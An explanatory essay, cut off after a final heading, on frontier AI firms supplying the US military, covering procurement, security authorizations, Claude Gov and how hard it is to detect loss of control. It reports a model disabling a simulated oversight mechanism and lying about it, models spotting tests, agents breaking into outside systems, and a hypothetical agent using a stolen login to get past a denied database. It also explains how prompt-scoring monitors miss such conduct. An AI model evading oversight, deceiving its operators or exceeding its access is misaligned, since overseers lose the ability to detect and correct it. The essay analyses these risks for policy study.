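# Frontier AI developers as defense vendors, and the difficulty of treating suppliers as hazards

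## Buying an AI system and assessing it as a hazard

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Between 2024 and 2026, several of them became suppliers to the US military and intelligence agencies. Several also say their models could one day escape human control. The government therefore relies on these products and also has to judge whether they are dangerous.

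There is a decent case that relying on a product makes an agency a worse judge of it, but also that a customer learns things about a model that no outside inspector could.

### What the companies sell

A model is a program that gets its behavior from training on enormous amounts of data, unlike ordinary software, which follows rules written by engineers. A model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Government users often get access to a model through a cloud provider or a defense integrator, a contractor such as Palantir or Anduril that builds other companies' models into military systems. Some developers also offer a government-specific model, trained or configured for government users.

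The clearest public account of what an AI developer supplies to the military comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment is limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot then alter the model, shut it down or see what users type into it. Upgrading the model requires training a new one and replacing the old one.

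The buyer also accepts a usage policy, which sets contractual limits on what it may do with the model. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Pentagon. The buyer does not get a full explanation of why the model behaves as it does, because nobody has one. Developers cannot fully predict what behaviors training will produce, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February 2026.

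### Loss of control and three other kinds of failure

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably detect, correct or stop. It is easy to confuse with other problems, so here is one example of each:

- Unreliability: the model fails at something everybody wanted it to do. Lawyers have filed briefs that cite court decisions a model made up. Anyone who looks up the citation can catch the mistake.
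- A security flaw: an outsider gets to steer the system. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes.
- Misuse: the model does what its user asks, and the user wants to do harm. A novice might get help with making a dangerous chemical.
- Loss of control: researchers gave a model a goal and told it to achieve the goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when they confronted it, produced false statements about what it had done.

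The last example involved no attacker or malicious user, and the mechanism that failed was the one meant to reveal failures. But it was a small laboratory demonstration, and people disagree about how much should count as loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that evades its operator's restrictions for an afternoon might meet the European wording but would fall far short of the report's definition.

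*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the authors separately rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The paper's overall grade for the evidence was "weakly plausible", which is not a probability. No study scored high on the last criterion, and the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

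The two reviews disagree about whether models can recognize when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, which would let them behave differently under test than in use. Uuk and colleagues rated this sort of self-awareness "weakly implausible" because the study with the soundest methods found evidence against it. Two other studies supported it, but they could not separate self-knowledge from memorization. If the 2026 report is right, an agency can run a careful acceptance test, get a good result and still learn little about how the model will behave in the field.

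Neither review claims that disaster is near. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control in the strict sense, and noted that experts disagree widely about later systems. It came out before the incidents of summer 2026, in which suppliers' agents broke into outside systems.

### Who buys and who assesses

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys AI for the Pentagon and promotes its use across the department. In July 2025 it announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies* in Intelligence Community News. The military services also buy and host models. The Army runs a shared workspace where the combatant commands and the Joint Staff can use commercial models. Intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude,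 since 2024. The General Services Administration arranges purchases that agencies across the government can use.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The National Security Agency judges whether a model has passed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Testers in the Pentagon check each model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use.

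The Pentagon therefore both buys AI systems and assesses them. CAISI only assesses them, but it has a small budget. The Associated Press, in a story that El Comercio published as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The center, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. The next one resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this arrangement will lead the center to soften its findings in deference to the industry, while others think that being closer to the president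 could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

### What a security authorization covers

A developer that announces government approval for its model usually means a security authorization. The main civilian one is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a shared review of cloud services. Young (2024), in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, wrote that the program's purpose is to "safely accelerate" agencies' adoption of these services.

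According to FedRAMP's guidance for assessor briefings, assessors examine the service's security controls, try to break in, and check that the documented boundary includes every component that matters. Microsoft, which sells AI services under the program, lists the program's concerns as identity, logging, data protection, configuration and supply chain. The Pentagon also uses Impact Levels for cloud services, based on how sensitive the data are. In the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, level 2 covers information cleared for public release and level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 5 adds national security systems, and level 6 covers information up to Secret. Claude had FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 approvals by June 2025.

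These checks are useful because an operator needs logs and access controls to notice and stop a misbehaving agent. But they concern the service around the model and are a poor guide to the model's own tendencies. When FedRAMP began prioritizing AI chat services in August 2025, its published criteria (2025) included single sign-on, role-based access, separation of customers' data, and demand from at least five major agencies. None of the criteria concerned how the model behaves, so a model with a strong tendency to work around its instructions could presumably meet all of them.

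FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that "far too many people" mistook an authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. The program now calls it a "certification" to correct that impression, and each agency must still make its own decision about the risk. Whether anyone checks a model for signs of loss of control before it goes into use therefore depends heavily on the agency that wants to use it.

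### Why buying might make an agency a worse judge

The claim is really several claims, and an agency could suffer from one of them without the others.

The vendor has most of the technical knowledge. It chose the training data, trained the model and did much of the testing, and the buyer learns about this largely from what the vendor chooses to disclose. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Pentagon officials that the limits he proposed came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An official who doubted him would have needed independent test results to check this. The government has some independent tests and is building more. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a scheme that grades models on data exclusive to the platform. Outside firms still do part of this work. FedScoop's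 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covers a 600-question chemistry test that a private company, Scale AI, developed with a government center.

Replacing an AI system already in use is disruptive. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, while the Pentagon had six months. The gap has political as well as technical causes, so it is only a rough measure of how hard replacement is, but it fits the idea that the difficulty grows as people build a model into other systems. An agency that would face months of disruption if it found something alarming has a reason not to look very hard.

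The buyer's measures of success favor use and availability. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced its awards as a way to accelerate adoption. An office with that aim can count users and the hours a system is available. A bad result from its own testers lowers both numbers, and the accidents those testers prevent don't appear in any count.

Classification hides adverse findings from most outside researchers. Some testing happens in classified settings, and although Congress may hear of a result, these researchers cannot tell a clean result from a worrying one that was kept secret. Unclassified material can be just as hard to get. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*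 (2026).

Finally, either side may lose access by criticizing the other. CAISI gets models because developers agree to supply them, so a developer that disliked its reports could become less forthcoming. In August 2026 the district court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Any vendor that saw this retaliation has less reason to volunteer information about what its own product cannot safely do.

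Secrecy and a lack of knowledge limit what people can find out about an AI system. Switching costs, adoption targets and the fear of losing access also make them less willing to find out. Hiring twenty good engineers would therefore help an agency that lacks knowledge much more than one that would rather not know.

### Why buying might make it a better one

The opposing case begins with Uuk and colleagues' finding that every study they reviewed was of doubtful relevance to real use. They recommend test environments much closer to deployment. A buyer has the deployment itself, with real tasks, real data and staff who know what a normal answer looks like. Some faults appear only in actual use, so an evaluator who sees a model for a few weeks before release will miss them. The argument is stronger for the Pentagon because Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude. If the model misbehaves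 there, the department and its contractors may be the only ones able to notice.

The buyer also controls much of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the damage a badly behaved system can do depends on how critical its surroundings are, what it can access and what it has permission to do. The agency that runs the system decides these things. To decide them well, it needs people who have worked with the model, and it is hard to see how it could train them without using a model.

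On testing rights, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations on every new Claude model before operational use. The testers write prompts that mimic real applications, then compare the model's answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, but it responds to feedback and requests.

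A large customer can also demand changes. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the company that his department had many other vendors to choose from. CAISI cannot make such a threat, and its annual budget is one-twentieth of the ceiling on one of CDAO's four awards.

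CAISI has examined dozens of models without buying them as working tools, often with their safeguards off, so buying a model is not the only way to get access to it. It is unclear what the Pentagon's testers look for. The court's account covers security and performance on realistic tasks but does not mention tests for deception or for evading oversight. A customer can use its bargaining power to get safety evidence, or a lower price, faster delivery or fewer restrictions.

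### Questions for each case

Both accounts are plausible in the abstract, so the useful evidence is what particular agencies did. Three questions help:

1. What could the agency test for itself? A right to run tests is worth little without staff, computing power and a version of the model that shows the behavior in question.
2. What did the agency do when it saw evidence of danger? It might have restricted the system, demanded a fix, told other agencies or carried on as before. An agency that never saw any such evidence has not really put either account to the test.
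3. Does something other than the purchase explain its conduct? Small budgets, political instructions, legal limits and ordinary secrecy can all produce the same silence. CAISI does not field models for military missions, yet it stopped publishing, so dependence on a fielded system cannot be the explanation there.

An important rival explanation is that the agency discounted the risk before it bought anything. People in AI policy often treat loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction, as the Institute for Security and Technology observed in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Officials who held that view in 2023 would have skipped the relevant tests however they acquired the model. Buying it might then have hardened their attitude or made no difference. To tell which, a researcher would want to know what the same officials said and did before the contract, and how agencies without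 a contract treated the same evidence.

The government as a whole no longer dismisses the subject, at least in its published guidance. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are for developers and cover training and evaluation, but not what an agency should do when the agent is one it has bought and deployed.

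## From bans on military use to Claude Gov

At the start of 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its chatbot, ChatGPT, for military work. Its usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Independent's *OpenAI*. On January 10, the company removed the words "military and warfare" from the policy. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed the change two days later.

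Over the next thirteen months, Meta made an exception to its ban, Anthropic partnered with a defense contractor, and Google dropped a pledge not to build weapons. By March 2025, the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a version of Claude Anthropic built for national security customers.

### Why the companies changed course

OpenAI gave two explanations for the change. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said the company wanted "universal principles" that people could easily remember and apply. The new policy still banned using the service to harm people and gave weapons as an example, but The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* noted that Felix would not say whether this ruled out military use in general. The second explanation was that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. In a statement carried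 by Army Technology, a spokesperson said it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this work. That would justify an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole category, which gave it much more room than the DARPA work needed.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the timing of OpenAI's policy change, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza. She called the remaining language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it, in remarks the institute republished in *OpenAI quietly deletes ban on using ChatGPT for military and warfare*. She also pointed to Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was reselling its software tools. The old ban may therefore have kept out fewer military users than its wording implied.

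In November 2024, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its Llama usage policy. It argued that American open models should support the country's security and become the world's standard ahead of Chinese ones. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had reportedly already adapted an older Llama model despite the policy, which Meta could do little to enforce once it had published the weights.

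*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* names fourteen Meta partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, that would build Llama into government software for work such as logistics, intelligence analysis and tracking terrorists' finances. One of them, Scale AI, had also retrained Llama 3 as Defense Llama, a model that can help plan military operations and analyze an adversary's vulnerabilities.

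The same week, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector* pointed out that Anthropic's terms already allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" and advance warning of possible military activities. Anthropic therefore did not have to delete a ban first.

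*Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that Claude would help agencies process large amounts of complex data quickly and help officials make decisions. In February 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* gave a much larger reason, the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies (Amodei, 2026). Amodei was by then in a public dispute with the Pentagon and had good reason to stress the company's patriotism, so his statement is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives in 2024 than one from that time would be.

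In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. It presented the work as a defensive project that would protect American personnel. Some employees reportedly asked on an internal forum how the company could keep the technology from being used against aircraft with people in them, and some brought up Skynet, the fictional air-defense system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

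In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Its executives now argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Employees criticized the decision on internal message boards, but had far less effect than in 2018.

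The companies cited clarity, the defense of democracies and competition with China as reasons for the change. None of them gave better control over its models as the main reason. The decisions may still have been right, since a developer can reasonably think its government is better off with an imperfect model than with none. But an agency could not infer from the change in policy that the product had become any safer to use. Critics worried mostly about who might get hurt and whether the companies would keep their word. Apart from the Skynet remark, few people seem to have asked whether the military could tell if one of these models was misbehaving.

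### How Claude Gov differs from Claude

Amodei claims that Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks and the first to supply custom models to national security customers. Scale AI's Defense Llama came before Claude Gov, but Scale had adapted another company's model.

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, about three months after the Pentagon started using it. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists better handling of intelligence and defense documents, foreign languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. The models "refuse less" when working with classified information. The company suggested uses ranging from intelligence analysis to strategic planning, and it limited access to people who work in classified environments. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in Nextgov's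 *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) that his team had built the models around customers' operational needs and "real-world feedback".

The drop in refusals makes sense for government users. The commercial version of Claude may decline to work with classified material. That is a sensible precaution when a stranger on the internet pastes in a secret document, but it serves no purpose when an intelligence analyst does so at work.

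A developer that relies on this sort of feedback to improve a model, though, will hear a lot about refusals and very little about cases where the model goes along with something it should have questioned or takes a shortcut nobody authorized. Refusals stop people from doing their jobs, so they complain, as staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did in 2025. The other faults may still produce a good-looking answer, and then nobody complains. Anthropic told the court that, outside the argument over usage restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. This is decent evidence that Claude was useful to them, but much weaker evidence that it was behaving as intended.

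Anthropic said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement included no results, so readers could not verify this. Results for the commercial Claude are an imperfect guide to Claude Gov because Anthropic trained the two differently.

The larger difference is in what surrounds the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version:

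- Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which is what developers mean by alignment work.
- Safeguards watch for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes step in.
- Users agree to a usage policy that rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

Claude Gov keeps the training, with adjustments, but its live safeguards are much more limited. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

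The Pentagon's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The third layer is just a written promise, but it is the only one of the three that reflects the developer's judgment about which jobs the model isn't ready for.

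### From Anthropic to a classified network

Anthropic trains and tests the model and supplies a copy, but it does not usually deal directly with the soldier or analyst who will use it. The Pentagon gets Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms. In the 2024 partnership, for example, Amazon provides the cloud computers and storage on which the model runs, and Palantir provides the AI Platform, the software that connects users to Claude and Claude to the agency's data. In July 2025 Anthropic wrote that Palantir had integrated Claude into "mission workflows" on classified networks.

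Going through a contractor made it easier for Anthropic to meet government requirements. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had an advantage. In November 2024, Palantir could offer Claude in a cloud environment for information up to Secret, seven months before Claude got its own approvals for sensitive but unclassified work. This order makes sense because the approvals apply to the cloud service around a model, and Palantir already had a suitable one.

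Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, after the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted it for 18 months. A facility clearance is a judgment that a company can protect classified information, based on things like its ownership, senior managers and security procedures. Investigators can examine all of these thoroughly without assessing how Claude behaves six hours into a difficult task.

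Once the Pentagon has tested and approved a version of Claude Gov, the model's weights do not change as people use it. An improved version is a different model and has to go through the testing again.

Once people are using the model, the roles look like this:

| Role | Who has it |
| --- | --- |
| Holding the weights | Anthropic has the originals; the deployed copy runs in a secure government environment that Anthropic cannot enter |
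| Testing a new version | Anthropic before delivery, then the cloud provider and the Pentagon |
| Seeing the prompts | The Pentagon and contractors it authorizes, but not Anthropic |
| Stopping the model | The Pentagon, but not Anthropic |
| Training a replacement | Anthropic |
| Approving the replacement | The Pentagon |

Most of what the public knows about this arrangement comes from Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion as a supplier, especially a sworn declaration by Ramasamy, the executive who promoted Claude Gov. He had an interest in the outcome, but the government offered no evidence against his account in the California case and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument.

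Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, had earlier claimed in a declaration that the company could still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic answered in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate case before a federal appeals court in Washington, that it has no "back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to change a running model. Cleared Anthropic engineers can work on a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision. By the time of the California judgment, government lawyers no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use.

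### Who would notice a misaligned model

Anthropic trained Claude and knows it best, but only people outside the company can observe how the model behaves at work in the Pentagon.

Suppose an analyst asks Claude, working as an agent with access to a few databases, to search several thousand intercepted messages and list every mention of a certain ship. One database denies it access. Claude finds another user's login details in a shared file, uses them to get in, and hands over an accurate list. Nobody has reported anything like this from a Pentagon system, but people who worry about loss of control have this kind of behavior in mind.

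The analyst sees a good list. The monitor has scored the analyst's prompt, which was an ordinary request, so the score is probably low. It was Claude's conduct that went wrong, and a monitor that scores prompts is a poor instrument for detecting that. Anthropic sees neither the prompt nor the score. It told the appeals court that it could not operate or access "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" once the model was in use. (A classifier in this sense is a smaller program that flags suspicious text, and a probe looks for warning signs in the model's internal activity.)

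The evidence would probably be in the access logs of Palantir, Amazon or the agency. Somebody would have to read those logs, notice that a login came from an unexpected place, and realize that the model had done this by itself. A security team might well catch it, since such teams look for stolen credentials. A subtler fault would be much harder to catch, such as a model consistently leaving out messages that made its earlier summaries look wrong. Somebody would have to redo part of the work and compare the results.

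If somebody does notice a fault, the Pentagon can cut off the model's access to the database or stop using the model. It would need Anthropic to fix the fault, because that means training a new model. Anthropic would need to know what happened, and the best evidence is a record of classified work that it has no right to see. The best solution is probably for the Pentagon to let cleared engineers examine that record, but they can only investigate faults that the Pentagon has already noticed and is willing to share.

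The alternative has serious drawbacks too. An intelligence agency's prompts reveal what it is interested in and what it doesn't know, so letting a supplier read them would create a security risk. A supplier that could switch off a misbehaving model could also switch off a well-behaved one in the middle of an operation, which the Pentagon said it feared. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cited its lack of control in court as a reason for the government to trust it. That may reassure a general who worries about interference from a vendor, but it also means that nobody outside the government and its contractors can pull back a dangerous model.

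People can also easily overestimate what Anthropic would see if it had access. It designed the safeguards on commercial Claude to detect activity it considers harmful, much of which is misuse by customers. Those safeguards would not necessarily catch a model that was quietly working around its instructions. Anthropic does have many commercial users, so it can compare an odd incident at one company with similar incidents elsewhere. A Pentagon security officer who finds something strange in the logs has far fewer cases to compare it with.

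Informal conversation could fill part of the gap, but it caused trouble for Anthropic. At some point before March 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a company that supplies the Pentagon with software about the use of Claude in a military operation. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still listed the question among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk. Suppliers that cannot see how their models are used have to ask, and they now know that the Pentagon may hold the question against them.

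Meta, unlike Anthropic, publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a contractor such as Scale AI can retrain a model, study its internals and run it on the customer's network. Some of the people who monitor the model in use may therefore have helped retrain it, although they did not do the original training. Meta has no more control over a copy of Llama on a classified network than Anthropic has over a copy of Claude. But a contractor with the weights and the right staff could at least investigate a fault without waiting for Meta.

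### What the tests before deployment can catch

The best answer to these concerns is that the Pentagon tests each version itself and does not have to take Anthropic's word. Anthropic maintains that the government can directly test any aspect of the model's behavior. Because the model is static, people use the same version that passed the tests. Customers of ordinary online AI services often lack this assurance, because the vendor may replace the model or change its instructions without telling them.

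This gives the Pentagon an advantage over most buyers. A good set of tests would show whether a model often invents facts about foreign armies, refuses half of its users' requests, or performs worse than the version it is replacing.

Testing can miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 tasks, and testers give it 1,000 tasks. The chance that they never see the fault is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 percent. If people then give the model a million tasks, they should expect about 100 failures. These figures are invented, but large organizations do use these systems widely. In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, was making Claude available to more than 10,000 people.

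The calculation also favors the testers by assuming that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If models can recognize tests, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they regularly do, more tests of the same kind won't help much.

A static model can also behave differently in a new setting, because its behavior depends on the instructions, documents and tools people give it as well as on its weights. If Claude passes tests that involve answering questions about intelligence reports, the department still doesn't know what it would do with permission to send messages or change files. The department would have to test the whole system again whenever it gave the model a new tool. The court record describes tests of each new model, which are easier to schedule than tests of each new tool.

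The government came close to making this argument. After dropping the claim that Anthropic could reach into a running model, its lawyers argued that AI is opaque and that a new version might contain vulnerabilities that would be hard to detect, though they had sabotage by the company in mind. The court was unimpressed, partly because the department controls when a new version goes into use, and partly because the department offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which regularly warns about the dangers of AI, pointed to the government's tests as a reason for reassurance.

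Anthropic also argued that all large language models are opaque, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concession settles that Claude was not unusual, but it also implies that the other models the Pentagon was buying at the time were at least as risky. Testers who might miss a flaw that a company had planted on purpose could just as easily miss one that arose by accident in training, and any supplier's model could have an accidental flaw.

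## The Pentagon's agreements with four developers

In June 2025, the Pentagon agreed to pay OpenAI up to $200 million for prototypes built on its most advanced models. In July it signed similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. Until then, the department had gotten Anthropic's Claude through Palantir and Amazon. Under the new agreements, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, dealt directly with the companies that train the models.

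CDAO (2025) said the awards would let it "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a later example. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that his team had sat in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The figure is his own, and it doesn't measure how often the agent gets the task wrong.

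CDAO also claimed that the partnerships would "increase the ability of these companies to understand and address critical national security needs", and it expected the department to gain experience with frontier AI in return. This is close to the argument that a buyer learns things an outside inspector can't, though CDAO was discussing adoption and did not mention learning to spot a dangerous model.

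### Ceilings, spending and the form of the agreements

The government may pay up to $200 million under each agreement, but the sum it has legally committed can be far smaller. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award, about 1 percent of the maximum. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, still lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999. Its entry also notes a one-year extension, to June 2027, and an increase of one dollar.

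The true total is unclear. Later amendments added work that the government has not described publicly, and money could also flow through other contracts. A defense official declined to answer directly when DefenseScoop asked whether CDAO had ordered anything under the four deals (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

The Pentagon first committed $2 million to OpenAI, about a fifth of CAISI's small annual budget. That sum is negligible to a developer with billions in revenue, so it would have given the Pentagon little bargaining power. The department's influence probably came from the prospect of more business and the prestige of having the US military as a customer.

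The OpenAI award was a prototype other transaction agreement, DefenseScoop reported. Such agreements are exempt from most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts. They let the Pentagon move quickly and work with companies that would otherwise avoid government paperwork. A successful prototype can also lead to a production contract without a new competition. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that these agreements are also "the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals".

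A prototype agreement can help an agency judge a hazard, because the agency can try a model on a small budget and walk away if it dislikes what it finds. But whether it finds a problem depends on how it defines a successful prototype. A team that only has to show that an agent saves time can succeed without checking whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

The companies described the work by how it would be used. OpenAI mentioned analyzing acquisition data and supporting cyber defense, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Google offered computing power for training models and a platform for agents, and xAI launched a product line called Grok for Government on the day of its award, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

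### What the contract documents contain

The fullest account of the terms comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records, and obtained more than 400 pages on the four deals. The government had redacted many of them heavily. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.)

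All four companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon could give them briefings on its missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for military uses. The companies would brief the department on how their models perform, comment on its AI strategies, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis. Google would run seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

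Sharing benchmarks with a developer helps it build a better military product, but can make them unreliable as tests. If a company trains its model on the Pentagon's questions, or on very similar ones, a high score no longer shows how well the model handles unfamiliar work. The department can avoid this by withholding some questions, but it is unclear whether it does.

Under the agreements, the companies would also take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict dangers from upcoming models. The reason given in the contracts was that frontier developers know what is coming next and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". The Pentagon therefore bought the models and advice on their risks from the same four companies, under the same agreements.

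There is a reasonable case for this, since the developers see new behavior in their models months before anyone else, and an agency that refused to listen to them would be worse off. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks".

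Khlaaf thinks vendors play up the chance that their products will escape control, which is the opposite of what one might expect from a vendor. An official who agreed with her would discount forecasts about loss of control, and might do so even when the evidence was good. She cited the cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' networks during testing as a reason to doubt that the two companies are fit to design safeguards. An agency could use its own test results to sort the sound warnings from the self-serving ones, but without them it has to decide how far to trust the company.

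On other safety terms the documents are thin, at least in the form the government released:

- Oversight: an amendment of February 27, 2026, which covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, has a section headed "System Oversight". The government redacted all of it. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the comparison means little.
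- Incident reporting: The Intercept describes no clause that obliges a company to tell the Pentagon when one of its models misbehaves elsewhere. The redacted passages may contain one.
- Weights: The Intercept reports no term giving the Pentagon the right to inspect a model's weights. In 2025 an Anthropic official told DefenseScoop, "we do not share our model weights". This is compatible with a copy of Claude running in a secure government environment, since a customer can run a program without having the right to take it apart.
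- Staff: under the same February amendment, OpenAI places engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help people set up and use its system.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's earlier AI center, raised the question about weights. He said the government could do much more with the raw weights than with ordinary access to a model. For instance, testers could look for warning signs in the model's internal activity or retrain a copy to see which behaviors appear.

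OpenAI's engineers could partly make up for the lack of such access. Anthropic told a court that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, but an OpenAI engineer working beside the users might notice an agent doing something odd and know what it meant. The engineers' job under the clause, however, is to make the system work for the customer, so they may well treat an odd result as a bug to get around.

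Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on the documents. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company's agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and that OpenAI would work with the department to deploy its tools safely. The government redacted the later deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

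### "Minimal refusal rates"

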